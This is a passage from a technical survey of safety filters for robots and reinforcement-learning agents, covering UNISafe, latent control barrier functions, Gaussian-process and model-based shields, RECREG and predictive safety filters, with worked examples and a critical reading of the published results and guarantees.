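Seo and colleagues developed UNISafe, a latent safety filter that also avoids transitions the world model cannot predict reliably. They first train the world model, then freeze it and train a separate ensemble of five or ten small networks. Each network $k$ predicts a normal distribution $p_k$ for the next latent state. An ensemble of complete world models would need far more computation, and it would be harder to train because the latent states its members predict would keep changing during training.

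The uncertainty score is the Jensen-Rényi divergence,

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -\log \int p(z)^2\,dz.$$

The function $H$, a form of Rényi entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of all predictions pooled together, and the second is the average spread of the individual ones. The difference therefore measures disagreement, and it has an exact formula for normal distributions. For two members with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart, it is

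$$u = -\log \frac{1 + e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}}{2}.$$

In the earlier stopping-distance example, the two members that disagree by 8 m score 0.69, and the two that agree but predict large noise score 0. The score measures disagreement relative to noise, so a 1 m gap between the means gives 0.38 if the standard deviation is 0.5 m, but only 0.008 if it is 4 m. The maximum for two equally noisy members is 0.69, so a score near that value indicates clear disagreement but doesn't distinguish a gap of 8 m from one of 80 m.

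### Adding unreliable predictions to the failure set

UNISafe extends the latent state by the uncertainty of the transition that led to it, giving the pair $(z, u)$. The margin becomes

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable uncertainty and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses recordings held back from training. A state now belongs to the failure set if the classifier labels it a failure or if the prediction that led to it is too uncertain.

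Suppose the jump in the example with the hallucinated margin of 4 has an uncertainty of 0.9, with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$. The margin at the third step becomes −0.4, so the value at the start is also −0.4 and the trigger fires two steps before the unreliable transition. UNISafe excludes the jump regardless of the reward, and its fallback learns to steer back to familiar states while that is still possible.

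Another version can halt the robot. It executes the proposed action if the predicted value is high enough, and otherwise considers the fallback's action. If that action is also too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for human help. In a demonstration with a Jenga tower, the robot continued when only the colour of the target block had changed, but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

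### Why the transition has to be scored

UNISafe scores the current latent state and action together, rather than checking whether the predicted state is familiar, because a hallucinated state usually is. In the example, the car lands in an ordinary safe place, but the step that takes it there is unfamiliar.

Seo and colleagues compared several scores on a Dubins car, using training data from 1,000 drives that never entered the failure set. Two of the scores estimate density, which is how common a state or transition is in the training data. Balanced accuracy averages the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that the filter labels correctly.

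| Uncertainty score | Safe states labelled correctly | Unsafe states labelled correctly | Balanced accuracy | Drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 93% | 95% | 0.94 | 97% |
| Total uncertainty | 88% | 97% | 0.93 | 94% |
| Density of state and action | 98% | 87% | 0.92 | 77% |
| Density of state alone | 99% | 56% | 0.77 | 64% |

State density missed 44% of the unsafe states. Including the action in the density score reduced this to 13%, which is the clearest evidence for scoring transitions. Using the divergence instead of total uncertainty made little difference here because the car's motion contains little noise.

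Uncertainty also helped when the training data did include the hazard. In another test, the data had 1,000 careful drives and only 50 random ones, some of which hit a round obstacle. The filter without uncertainty labelled 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starts, with the car facing the obstacle, the fallback stayed safe 63% of the time without uncertainty and 82% with UNISafe. Over about 10,000 starts of all kinds, the rates were almost equal, at 98% without uncertainty and 97% with UNISafe. With 500 or more random drives in the data, both filters had a balanced accuracy of 0.97.

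In the car experiments, driving out of the mapped area was safe but unfamiliar, so UNISafe would have penalized a successful escape. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to turn off the penalty outside that area. Without that information, a robot might treat its only way out as a failure.

### Block plucking and Jenga

In a larger simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recorded attempts, both safe and unsafe. Each version then ran from 1,000 random starts.

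| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Compared with running the robot without a filter, UNISafe halved the failures (toppled blocks) and completed more runs, but it replaced more than a third of the actions. The version that used total uncertainty had a failure rate two percentage points lower than UNISafe's, a difference that could be due to chance. It left 28% of runs unfinished, compared with 8% for UNISafe, because it also intervened when the outcome was merely noisy.

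The benefit depended on the control policy. With a policy trained to imitate successful demonstrations, the filter without uncertainty increased failures from 44% to 51%. UNISafe reduced them to 15%, but 28% of runs were unfinished. Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with a soft uncertainty penalty, using the same data and divergence score. The penalty did not replace a run-time filter, since this policy failed in 63% of runs on its own and in 26% with UNISafe.

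The researchers had a real robot arm replay 50 recorded Jenga action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that ignored uncertainty, even though they had given that filter a higher alarm threshold, which should have made it intervene sooner. Because every sequence was dangerous, the test measures how rarely UNISafe missed a real danger, but not how often it would interrupt safe play. In a separate demonstration, a human operator could tilt and extract blocks freely under UNISafe as long as the movements were safe.

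### Confident errors

Seo and colleagues provide a statistical guarantee only for the uncertainty detector. The guarantee limits how often the detector flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar, but does not ensure that the robot avoids failures. The value function is an approximation. The ensemble is separate from the world model, so its members may agree on a transition that the world model predicts badly. The recursion uses average outcomes and does not account for worst-case noise. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar state and meets no new disturbances.

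Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested what happens when that last assumption fails. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a Dubins car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The Jensen-Rényi score stayed low everywhere, including the slippery zone, because the ensemble had learned the old speed and the score does not compare predictions with the car's actual motion. UNISafe reacted too late, and the car hit an obstacle.

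Cao and Bansal make this comparison directly. After each step, their filter measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder derives from the new image. Recent errors determine a radius $r$, and the filter uses the lowest value within that radius of the next prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z - \hat z\| \le r} V(z).$$

In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius widened and the fallback steered the car away in time. This resembles the drone's check of its disturbance bound against new measurements and has the same weakness, because the car must drive onto the slippery surface before the filter can react. The filter partly compensates by starting each run with the largest allowed radius.

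### Hazards that the latent state leaves out

Comparing predictions with images cannot reveal a danger that the images do not show. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the fallback had to lift the pan before the wax reached 72°C. A filter that used colour and infrared cameras lifted it in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, the robot failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

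With the colour camera alone, the main problem was the fallback, which usually left the pan on the hotplate after the trigger fired. The trigger itself fired further from the temperature limit, on average, than with both cameras. In one recorded run, the colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating while the robot was lifting the pan. A fallback trained in such a model has little chance of learning that lifting helps. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy improved the fallback by training the model to reconstruct infrared images from colour images alone. The fallback then lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still intervened earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures, because the colour camera could not measure how hot the wax was.

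Other dangers become visible only when it is too late to avoid them. In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera showed a spill clearly once it had happened, but beforehand the model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that later caused one. With a touch sensor in the gripper, it made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

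The researchers then lowered the alarm thresholds until rice spilled in only 14% of trials with a full bottle, both with and without the touch sensor. At these thresholds, the robot did not pour from 40% of the empty bottles with the sensor and 82% without it. A stricter threshold can make up for missing information, but only by stopping the robot in many harmless cases.

An encoder can discard a hazard that is plainly visible, because a world model may predict what happens next well while ignoring a small object that matters for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this in a simulated maze where a planner pushed a ball past a block. The study used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. A filter using the world model's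 latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. When safety labels were added to the world model's training, it separated only 10% of the pairs. An encoder trained only on safety labels separated 86%.

To compare how cautious a filter must be with each latent state, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and counted the safe transitions that shared a cell with a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must block all of these to block every recorded danger. They made up about 96% of safe transitions for the world model's latent state and 45% for the separate encoder.

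Trained filters can make finer distinctions within a cell, but the ranking stayed the same. With thresholds set so that each filter missed about 2% of all dangerous actions, the filter on the world model's latent state blocked 30% of safe actions, and the filter with the separate encoder blocked 16%. Despite the similar overall miss rates, the first filter missed 15% of the dangers caused by the block, compared with 3% for the second. With the separate encoder, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals, the same as without a filter, but the ball touched the walls in 6% of runs. With the filter on the world model's latent state, these figures were 39% and 1%. All these results come from a single simulated environment.

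### Smoother interventions with latent barrier functions

The filters for the sweets and the Jenga tower switch completely from the proposed action to the fallback. This can prevent a spill and still ruin the task. A robot that has gripped a bag at the wrong end, for example, may just hold it on the table. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, instead looked for the smallest change that makes the proposed action acceptable. A control barrier function $B$ is positive in a safe region and limits how quickly the agent may approach its edge:

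$$B(s_{t+1}) \ge \alpha\, B(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

If $B$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, any action that leaves $B$ at 9 or more is allowed, and the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action. Younger's planner used a constraint of the same form, based on distance to a hazard. In principle, the safety value from the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion can serve as $B$, because from any safe state some action keeps that value from falling.

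Learned safety values have been unsuitable for this because of the classifier. Its output is almost the same for all safe states and drops abruptly at the edge of the failure set. The safety value inherits this shape, so most actions look equally safe until the last moment. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove that a smooth classifier leads to a smooth value under certain conditions. If $L_\ell$ and $L_V$ limit how steeply the classifier and the value can change, $L$ is the stretching factor of the dynamics, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, then

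$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\Big\{1, \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L}\Big\} \quad \text{if } \gamma L < 1.$$

If the system does not magnify differences, the value is never steeper than the classifier. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L = 1.1$, it can be up to ten times as steep. The limit on $L$ is restrictive when $\gamma$ is close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the final setting in UNISafe, $L$ must be below about 1.0001, which excludes systems that noticeably magnify small differences.

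LatentCBF changes the training in two ways. First, it adds a penalty that keeps the classifier's slope between safe and failed examples close to a chosen value, which requires no new labels. In a simulated car test, this cut the largest jump in the classifier's output between steps by 86%. Second, it trains the value function on equal shares of actions from the fallback and from a task policy. Earlier filters learned values mostly from the fallback's actions, which made them unreliable for the actions a task policy would propose.

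At run time, the filter compares thousands of possible actions and chooses the acceptable one closest to the proposed one. A network estimates each action's value directly from the current latent state, so the filter can check 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds. Running the world model for each action took 115 milliseconds for only 30 actions, and the computer ran out of memory at 50.

The main test again used a real robot and an open bag of sweets, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the robot spilled sweets in 62% of trials and lifted the bag successfully in 38%. Both the switching filter and LatentCBF prevented all spills, but with the switching filter the robot stalled in 62% of trials, so its success rate was still 38%. With LatentCBF, it stalled in 20% and succeeded in 80%. A version of LatentCBF without the slope penalty did no better than the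 switching filter, so the smooth classifier was probably essential.

Most of the gain came from the starting position where the robot always spilled without a filter and LatentCBF succeeded in every trial. In a more varied starting position, the robot still stalled 60% of the time, sometimes because the filter had moved it into situations that the task policy had never learned to handle. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates like those in UNISafe. A filter that corrects actions gradually could then also detect when its corrections are taking the robot into unfamiliar situations.

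## Shields that test whether a fixed fallback policy can still recover

Hamilton-Jacobi methods and latent safety filters must compute the best possible actions from every state. A shield can avoid this difficult calculation by fixing one fallback policy in advance and testing only whether that policy could still recover after the proposed action.

### From a known model to a simulated fallback

Shielding entered reinforcement learning in 2018, when Alshiekh and colleagues adapted it from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves that systems obey written rules. For a state $s$ and a proposed action $a$, a shield has the general form

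$$\text{shield}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \text{ passes the test in } s, \\ \pi_{\text{fallback}}(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Goodall and Belardinelli explain in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the original shielding method needs a finite model of everything in the environment that matters for safety. A computer treats safety as a game against the environment. It marks the states that break the safety rule, then marks every state in which no action is certain to avoid a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The shield allows an action if it cannot lead to a marked state. It prevents every violation and interferes only when it has to, but both properties hold only within the model. Engineers often have no such model, and for a task with camera images the list of states would be far too long.

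Later shields examine only the futures that start in the current state. Bounded prescience shielding, for example, searches for a safe path in a copy of an Atari game. The controller has 18 actions, so there are about 1.9 million five-step paths, and in the worst case the search has to try them all.

Model predictive shielding, which Bastani published in 2021, follows a single path instead. It relies on an invariant set, which is another name for a terminal set that the fallback never leaves. For each proposed action, the shield does the following:

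1. Simulate the proposed action for one step.
2. Simulate the fallback for up to $N$ further steps.
3. Allow the action if the simulated run stays out of the failure set and reaches the invariant set. Otherwise, execute the fallback.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 12 m from a traffic queue, and its main policy would keep it at that speed. Braking fully at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop. The shield checks every tenth of a second, in which time the car travels 1 m. It allows the first step, which leaves 11 m, and the second, which leaves exactly 10 m. A third step would leave 9 m, so the shield rejects it and the car brakes. The braking will succeed because the shield tested this exact manoeuvre one step earlier. An agent that starts in the invariant set therefore always has a tested way to return to it, however badly its main policy behaves.

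This reasoning requires an exact simulation, so Bastani's method assumes known, deterministic dynamics. A later statistical version handles randomness by sampling many runs from a known model of the random dynamics, but it needs more samples as the tolerated risk gets smaller.

### A shield with a Gaussian process model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the known dynamics with a Gaussian process fitted to the agent's own experience. A state counts as recoverable if the proposed action, followed by the fallback, keeps the agent safe and brings it into the invariant set within $N$ steps. Because of noise and model error, the shield can only require this with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_t$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the tolerance at step $t$.

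The Gaussian process predicts a mean $\mu_t$ and a covariance $\Sigma_t$ for every step of the simulated recovery, using moment matching. Around each mean, the shield draws an ellipsoid that should contain almost all possible states:

$$\mathcal{E}_t = \{\, s : (s - \mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (s - \mu_t) \le z^2 \,\}.$$

The number $z$ sets the ellipsoid's size in standard deviations. Goodall and Belardinelli take $z$ from the one-dimensional normal distribution, where a tolerance of 0.01% gives $z = 3.72$. The shield allows the proposed action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one also lies inside the invariant set.

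If the safe region is a box, the test is one check per state variable. In one simulated task, a cart must balance a pole and keep its angle within 0.2095 radians (12 degrees) of upright. If the model predicts an angle of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the ellipsoid reaches 0.187 and passes. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it reaches 0.224, and the shield rejects the action. For other flat-sided regions, a small optimization finds the point of the ellipsoid that extends furthest across each side. If there are obstacles, the ellipsoid must not overlap them.

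The same calculation makes the car brake earlier when its model is less certain. If the predicted stopping point has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the shield needs a margin of 0.74 m, so the car brakes at 11 m instead of 10 m. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the margin is 1.86 m and the car brakes at 12 m.

To limit the risk over a whole run, Goodall and Belardinelli use the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are related. If each of 200 allowed actions carries a risk of at most 0.01%, the total risk is at most 2%. For a run without a fixed end, the tolerances have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, as in

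$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\,\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2},$$

which adds up to $\epsilon$. With a total of 2%, the first action may carry a risk of 1.2%, but the 200th only about 3 in 10 million. Such a shield becomes stricter the longer the agent runs.

### How much risk the ellipsoids leave out

Goodall and Belardinelli's proof assumes that each ellipsoid contains at least $1 - \epsilon_t$ of the probability. This assumption is false for systems with several state variables when $z$ comes from the one-dimensional distribution. The table shows how much of a normal distribution lies outside the ellipsoid when $z = 3.72$.

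| State variables | Probability outside the ellipsoid |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10% |
| 4 (cart and pole) | 0.78% |
| 11 (hopping robot) | 24% |

An ellipsoid that contains 99.99% of a four-dimensional distribution needs $z = 4.85$. The published settings list 3.82, which leaves about 0.6% of the distribution outside.

The shortfall matters less if the unsafe region has a single flat boundary. An ellipsoid that just touches such a boundary leaves a probability of only 0.01% beyond it, and the rest of the 0.78% lies in safe directions. But the cart has four boundaries, two for its position and two for the pole's angle, and each can be crossed at any of the 20 steps of a recovery. In the worst case, the risk of a single check is 4 × 20 × 0.01% = 0.8%, and over 200 checks the union bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee. The real risk is probably far smaller, because the ellipsoids seldom touch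 all the boundaries and the errors at neighbouring steps are similar. Raising $z$ to about 5.5 would cover all 20 steps in four dimensions. This needs no extra computation, but it makes the safety margins about 50% wider.

The published figures for the tolerance are also inconsistent. The main results table gives a tolerance of 0.001% per step, which would guarantee a safety probability of 99.8% over 200 steps and 99% over 1,000. But the table lists 98% for most 200-step tasks and 90% for 1,000-step tasks, which corresponds to a tolerance of 0.01%. For two driving tasks, it lists 99% over 200 steps, which fits neither tolerance. Goodall and Belardinelli also estimate that a sampling method would need about 46,000 simulated runs per check at 0.001%, but the formula gives that number for 0.01% and about 460,000 for 0.001%. The experiments therefore probably used a tolerance of 0.01%, ten times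 the stated value.

The ellipsoids also depend on the predictions being close to normally distributed. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this by drawing 5,000 sample trajectories per task and measuring how lopsided and heavy-tailed they were. Most steps passed in the cart and mountain-driving tasks, but every step from 12 to 20 failed in the obstacle tasks. The measured deviations were small, and a test with 5,000 samples detects even slight ones. But the shield relies on events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 5,000 samples contain an average of only 0.5 such events, so the test provides little evidence about them. It also ends at step 20, although Goodall and Belardinelli give 40 steps as a suitable recovery horizon for three of the four obstacle tasks.

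Another assumption is that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its error never exceeds some multiple $\beta$ of its predicted variance. The shield never uses $\beta$, so an ellipsoid of size $z$ may be too small to cover that error. Moment matching can make this worse by understating the uncertainty of a long recovery.

The fallback and its invariant set are derived independently of the learned model. For the cart, Goodall and Belardinelli computed both from the true equations of motion. The method therefore suits systems whose dynamics engineers understand well near one resting point but poorly elsewhere.

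### Perfect records and constant intervention

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. By the end of training, it had no safety violations in any of them. Two versions of model predictive shielding also had none, but they used the exact dynamics, with the noise removed. Unshielded methods that penalize violations during training often earned more reward but were less safe. In the second obstacle task, one of them earned an average reward of 34.2 and violated the constraint in every episode, while the agent with the Gaussian process shield earned 22.9 with no violations. The shield can also greatly reduce reward. When the cart had to keep moving while balancing the pole, the shielded agent earned 30.7, compared with 152 for an unshielded method that was safe in 98% of episodes.

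These records describe the end of training. Early in training, the agent violated the constraints because the Gaussian process had too little data and its uncertainty estimates were wrong. Goodall and Belardinelli mention these violations but do not report how many. Training also begins with data from random actions, which the shield does not check. The guarantee therefore holds only once the model is calibrated, and the method has no test for when that happens. Fisac and colleagues' drone, by comparison, checked its disturbance bound against new measurements during flight.

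The trained policies remained unsafe without the shield, so the agent always needs it, and the speed of the check matters. For the cart, choosing one action took 1.65 seconds with a 20-step recovery, compared with 36 seconds for a method that sampled 5,000 runs. A 36-second delay is workable only in simulation, because a real pole would fall before the action was chosen.

The hardest test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables and three motors. The shield intervened at every step, so the robot never used its learned policy. It stood still and had no safety violations, earning exactly 1,000 points, one for each step it stayed upright.

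Goodall and Belardinelli designed a fallback that balances the robot around one upright pose, then enlarged a region around that pose (the invariant set) until the fallback could no longer keep the robot inside. The largest region that passed was tiny compared with the robot's normal range of movement, so the shield rated almost every state as unrecoverable. A count of zero violations is therefore informative only alongside the share of actions that the shield replaced. They checked each candidate region with 256 simulated runs, which doesn't prove that the fallback always keeps the robot inside. If all 256 runs succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence), over 100 times the tolerance of 0.01%.

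### Sampling the agent's own plans

Another line of shields began with tasks that had no available fallback or invariant set. Latent shielding, introduced by He and colleagues in 2021, learns a world model and uses it to simulate the agent's own task policy for 15 steps. If the simulated future is unsafe, a backup policy takes over.

This tests whether the agent would break a rule if it carried on as planned, not whether the fallback could still rescue it. Suppose the car's task policy always keeps its speed. With a three-second horizon, the shield triggers 30 m from the queue, 20 m earlier than necessary. With a half-second horizon, it triggers too late, like the short constant-speed forecast in the first example. Because the shield never simulates the fallback, it triggers at the right time only if the horizon happens to match the time the fallback needs.

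In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli extended the idea in approximate model-based shielding, or AMBS. A longer simulation would accumulate more error, so they kept the 15 steps and added a safety critic, a network that estimates the cost of violations beyond them. Each check works as follows:

1. Simulate 512 futures in the world model, starting with the proposed action and continuing with the task policy.
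2. Add up the predicted cost of each future, where one violation costs $C$ and later violations count slightly less.
3. Add the critic's estimate for everything after step 15.
4. Count the future as safe if the total is below $\gamma^{29} C$, the cost of a single violation at step 30. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
5. Allow the action if at least 99% of the futures are safe. Six unsafe futures are enough to trigger the backup policy.

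The critic extends the horizon, but it predicts an average, so the shield can miss a likely violation. With $\gamma = 0.997$, the value used in the later experiments, the limit is about 92% of $C$. Suppose a simulated future ends in a state with a 50% chance of a violation soon afterwards. The critic should predict about half of $C$, which is below the limit, so the future counts as safe. The shield would allow the action even if all 512 simulated futures ended this way.

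Goodall and Belardinelli also derived how many samples such a shield needs. To estimate the probability of a violation to within $\epsilon$, with confidence $1 - \delta$, it needs

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}$$

simulated futures, provided that the model's one-step probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon/n$ over a horizon of $n$ steps. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.09. With 512 futures, the formula gives a confidence of only about 75%, and 99% would take about 1,300. Over 30 steps, the model's one-step error would have to stay below 0.3 percentage points in every state, which nobody can verify for a world model that learns from images.

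The experiments tested AMBS on five Atari games with safety rules such as "never crash the car". Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and the table compares AMBS with the same agent without a shield.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with AMBS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
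| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

In every game, the shielded agent's best score was about equal to or higher than the unshielded agent's, probably because the rules mostly forbid things that also lose points. In Seaquest, the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. But each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. On Enduro, an older agent without a world model or a shield had only 108,000 violations. Even the best result includes more than 10,000 violations because the shield had to learn its model, critic and backup policy from scratch.

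### RECREG: a learned fallback inside the test

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines the two approaches. It simulates the proposed action and then the fallback, as model predictive shielding does, but it learns the fallback. It trains the fallback only to minimize the probability of ever breaking the safety rule, and trains a separate task policy to earn reward. The shield allows an action if the estimated probability of a violation under the fallback is below the tolerance. RECREG assumes that any unacceptable risk will show up within a fixed number of steps, just as a car that can no longer stop will hit the queue within seconds, so it does not use an invariant set.

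RECREG also handles rules that depend on the past. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and one rule requires it to surface within 30 steps of picking one up. A screen image does not show how many steps remain. RECREG's version for small problems counts them with a simple automaton and adds the count to the agent's state. The failure set can then be defined over these states, so the shield can intervene while the submarine still has time to reach the surface.

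RECREG also allocates its risk budget more carefully than a method that gives each step an equal share. Suppose the total budget is 1%, and at every step the fallback has a 0.3% chance of failing at some later point. Subtracting 0.3% each time would use up nearly the whole budget in three steps, while counting much of the same future risk three times. RECREG subtracts only the risk of a violation at the next step and carries the rest forward.

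Goodall and Belardinelli tested three ways to estimate the risk. The exact mode uses the true transition probabilities, the model-based mode estimates them by counting what happened after each action, and the model-free mode learns the violation probability directly. Results from their small Pac-Man game, which has 8,124 states, show how much the source of the estimate matters. The agent earns one point for collecting a piece of food and must avoid a ghost in at least 99% of episodes.

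| Mode | Safe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Model-based | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| Model-free | 89.4% | 0.912 |

With the true probabilities, the agent was safe and almost always got the food, but with estimated ones it either seldom got the food or met the ghost in about a tenth of episodes. RECREG came closer to its safety targets in smaller environments, where the agent can visit every state often.

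The guarantee for the model-based mode holds only after the agent has visited every combination of state and action enough times. For a grid world with 400 states and the published settings, the formula in the proof requires about 38 billion visits to each combination. Such bounds are usually very pessimistic, and the agent performed well with far less data. Its results are therefore evidence that the method works in these environments, but they don't confirm the guarantee.

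For tasks with images, RECREG uses a world model and simulates 512 futures per check. Its guarantee is vacuous for these tasks. The tolerance is a 1% chance of violation per step, so the union bound over an episode reaches 100% after 100 steps, and a Seaquest episode can last 27,000 steps. The 512 futures are also too few for the listed estimation error of 1% and confidence of 99%, which would take about 106,000.

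The image-based experiments also tested whether simulating the fallback works better than simulating the task policy. In Seaquest, with the rule about surfacing within 30 steps, RECREG had 2.5 violations per 10,000 steps and AMBS had 2.0, compared with 17.9 without a shield. RECREG earned slightly more reward, 2,700 against 2,480. On three robot navigation tasks from Safety Gym, Goodall and Belardinelli found that the two shields performed almost the same. Both cut violations by about 90% or more, but they also reduced reward, by over 60% on the task with the most obstacles. With five training runs per method, the remaining differences between the shields could easily be due to chance.

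Simulating the fallback is the better test in principle because it checks whether recovery is still possible. In these experiments, both shields used the same type of world model and had to learn their fallbacks in it, so model errors or a weak fallback may have outweighed this advantage. A weak fallback also makes the shield reject actions from which a better recovery exists. Predictive safety filters address this by searching for a new recovery plan at every step.

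## Predictive safety filters that search for an escape plan

Before each action, a predictive safety filter has to solve an optimization problem rather than test one fixed fallback. It searches for a plan that ends somewhere safe and whose first action is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed.

### The smallest change that leaves a way out

Let $a_t$ be the proposed action and $\tilde a_0, \dots, \tilde a_{N-1}$ the actions of a possible plan. The filter solves

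$$\min_{\tilde a_0,\dots,\tilde a_{N-1}} \|a_t - \tilde a_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_k \subseteq S, \;\; \tilde a_k \in A, \;\; R_N \subseteq T.$$

Here $R_k$ is the reachable set after $k$ steps of the plan, $S$ contains the permitted states, and $A$ contains the actions the machine can perform. $T$ is a terminal set, and a known controller can keep the system inside it indefinitely. The machine executes $\tilde a_0$ and then solves the problem again from its new state. If the proposed action begins an acceptable plan, the filter leaves it unchanged.

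Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 17.6 m from a traffic queue. It chooses an action once per second, and its planned action is to keep its speed. After one second it would be 7.6 m from the queue, but it needs 10 m to stop. A shield whose fallback is full braking would brake at 5 m/s² immediately. The filter finds that braking at 1 m/s² is enough for the next second. The car then travels 9.5 m and slows to 9 m/s, and it can still stop in the remaining 8.1 m by braking fully.

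Filters of this kind with learned models go back to *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018), which used a Gaussian process. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) described a filter that works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Why one plan leads to the next

Suppose the filter has found an acceptable ten-step plan and the system has executed the first step. The remaining nine steps still lead into the terminal set, and the terminal controller can supply a tenth that keeps the system there. Together, these ten steps form an acceptable plan for the new state. A system that starts with an acceptable plan will therefore always have one, a property called recursive feasibility.

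The solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists. Koller and colleagues therefore store the last successful plan. Whenever the solver finds nothing, the system executes the next stored action, and the terminal controller takes over when the stored plan runs out. Their safety proof relies on this stored plan, so the solver doesn't have to succeed at every step.

The argument requires the real next state to lie inside the predicted set $R_1$. In the earlier example, the model overestimates the car's braking as 5.5 m/s² instead of 5, so the car starts to brake only 9.1 m from the queue. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the car is moving at 9.5 m/s with 8.1 m left, but it would need 8.2 m to stop even at the model's braking rate. The solver finds no plan, and by then it is too late to prevent the collision in which the stored plan ends. A solver failure after a successful start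 is thus a sign that either the model is wrong or the solver missed a solution.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make a filter fail. They add a second optimization problem, which always has a solution because its constraints are soft. Its solution gradually steers the system back to states where the original filter works. This can recover a system that has drifted slightly outside its limits, but it can't help a car that no longer has room to avoid a crash.

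### From Gaussian processes to ensembles

Koller and colleagues start from a rough physical model and fit a Gaussian process to its errors. At each step, they enclose all states the system could reach in an ellipsoid, and the sequence of ellipsoids forms a tube around the plan. Their confidence bound covers the whole unknown function at once, so they don't need moment matching's assumption that errors at different steps are independent.

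This caution makes the tube grow quickly. A test on a simulated pendulum compared horizons of one to five steps. With one step, the pendulum could barely leave its initial safe region. Four steps worked best, because with five the final ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the terminal set. The experiments used a fixed bound of two standard deviations instead of the theoretical bound, which can be overly cautious.

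Gaussian processes are slow on large datasets, so *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with an ensemble of five neural networks. Its filter, XMPSC, computes a separate tube for each network and accepts a plan only if all five tubes satisfy the constraints. A single badly fitted network can therefore block a harmless action. The solver failed on at most 2% of steps in most tasks, but on about 39% in the worst case, a simulated two-jointed arm. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters 20% off, cut constraint violations about tenfold.

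XMPSC's safety argument assumes that the real system always stays inside one of the tubes, or at least between them. Five networks are a small sample for this. Even if the real system were drawn at random from the same pool as the networks, its next position along one axis would fall outside the range of their five average predictions a third of the time. The allowance for noise in each tube partly compensates for this.

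XMPSC also ignores disagreement between the networks unless it pushes a tube across a constraint. Suppose the five networks predict that a drone in a large empty hall will end up at five points several metres apart. All five points are inside the walls, so the plan passes, although predictions this far apart are clearly unreliable. An optimizer that searches for any acceptable plan can exploit this by choosing plans with unreliable predictions.

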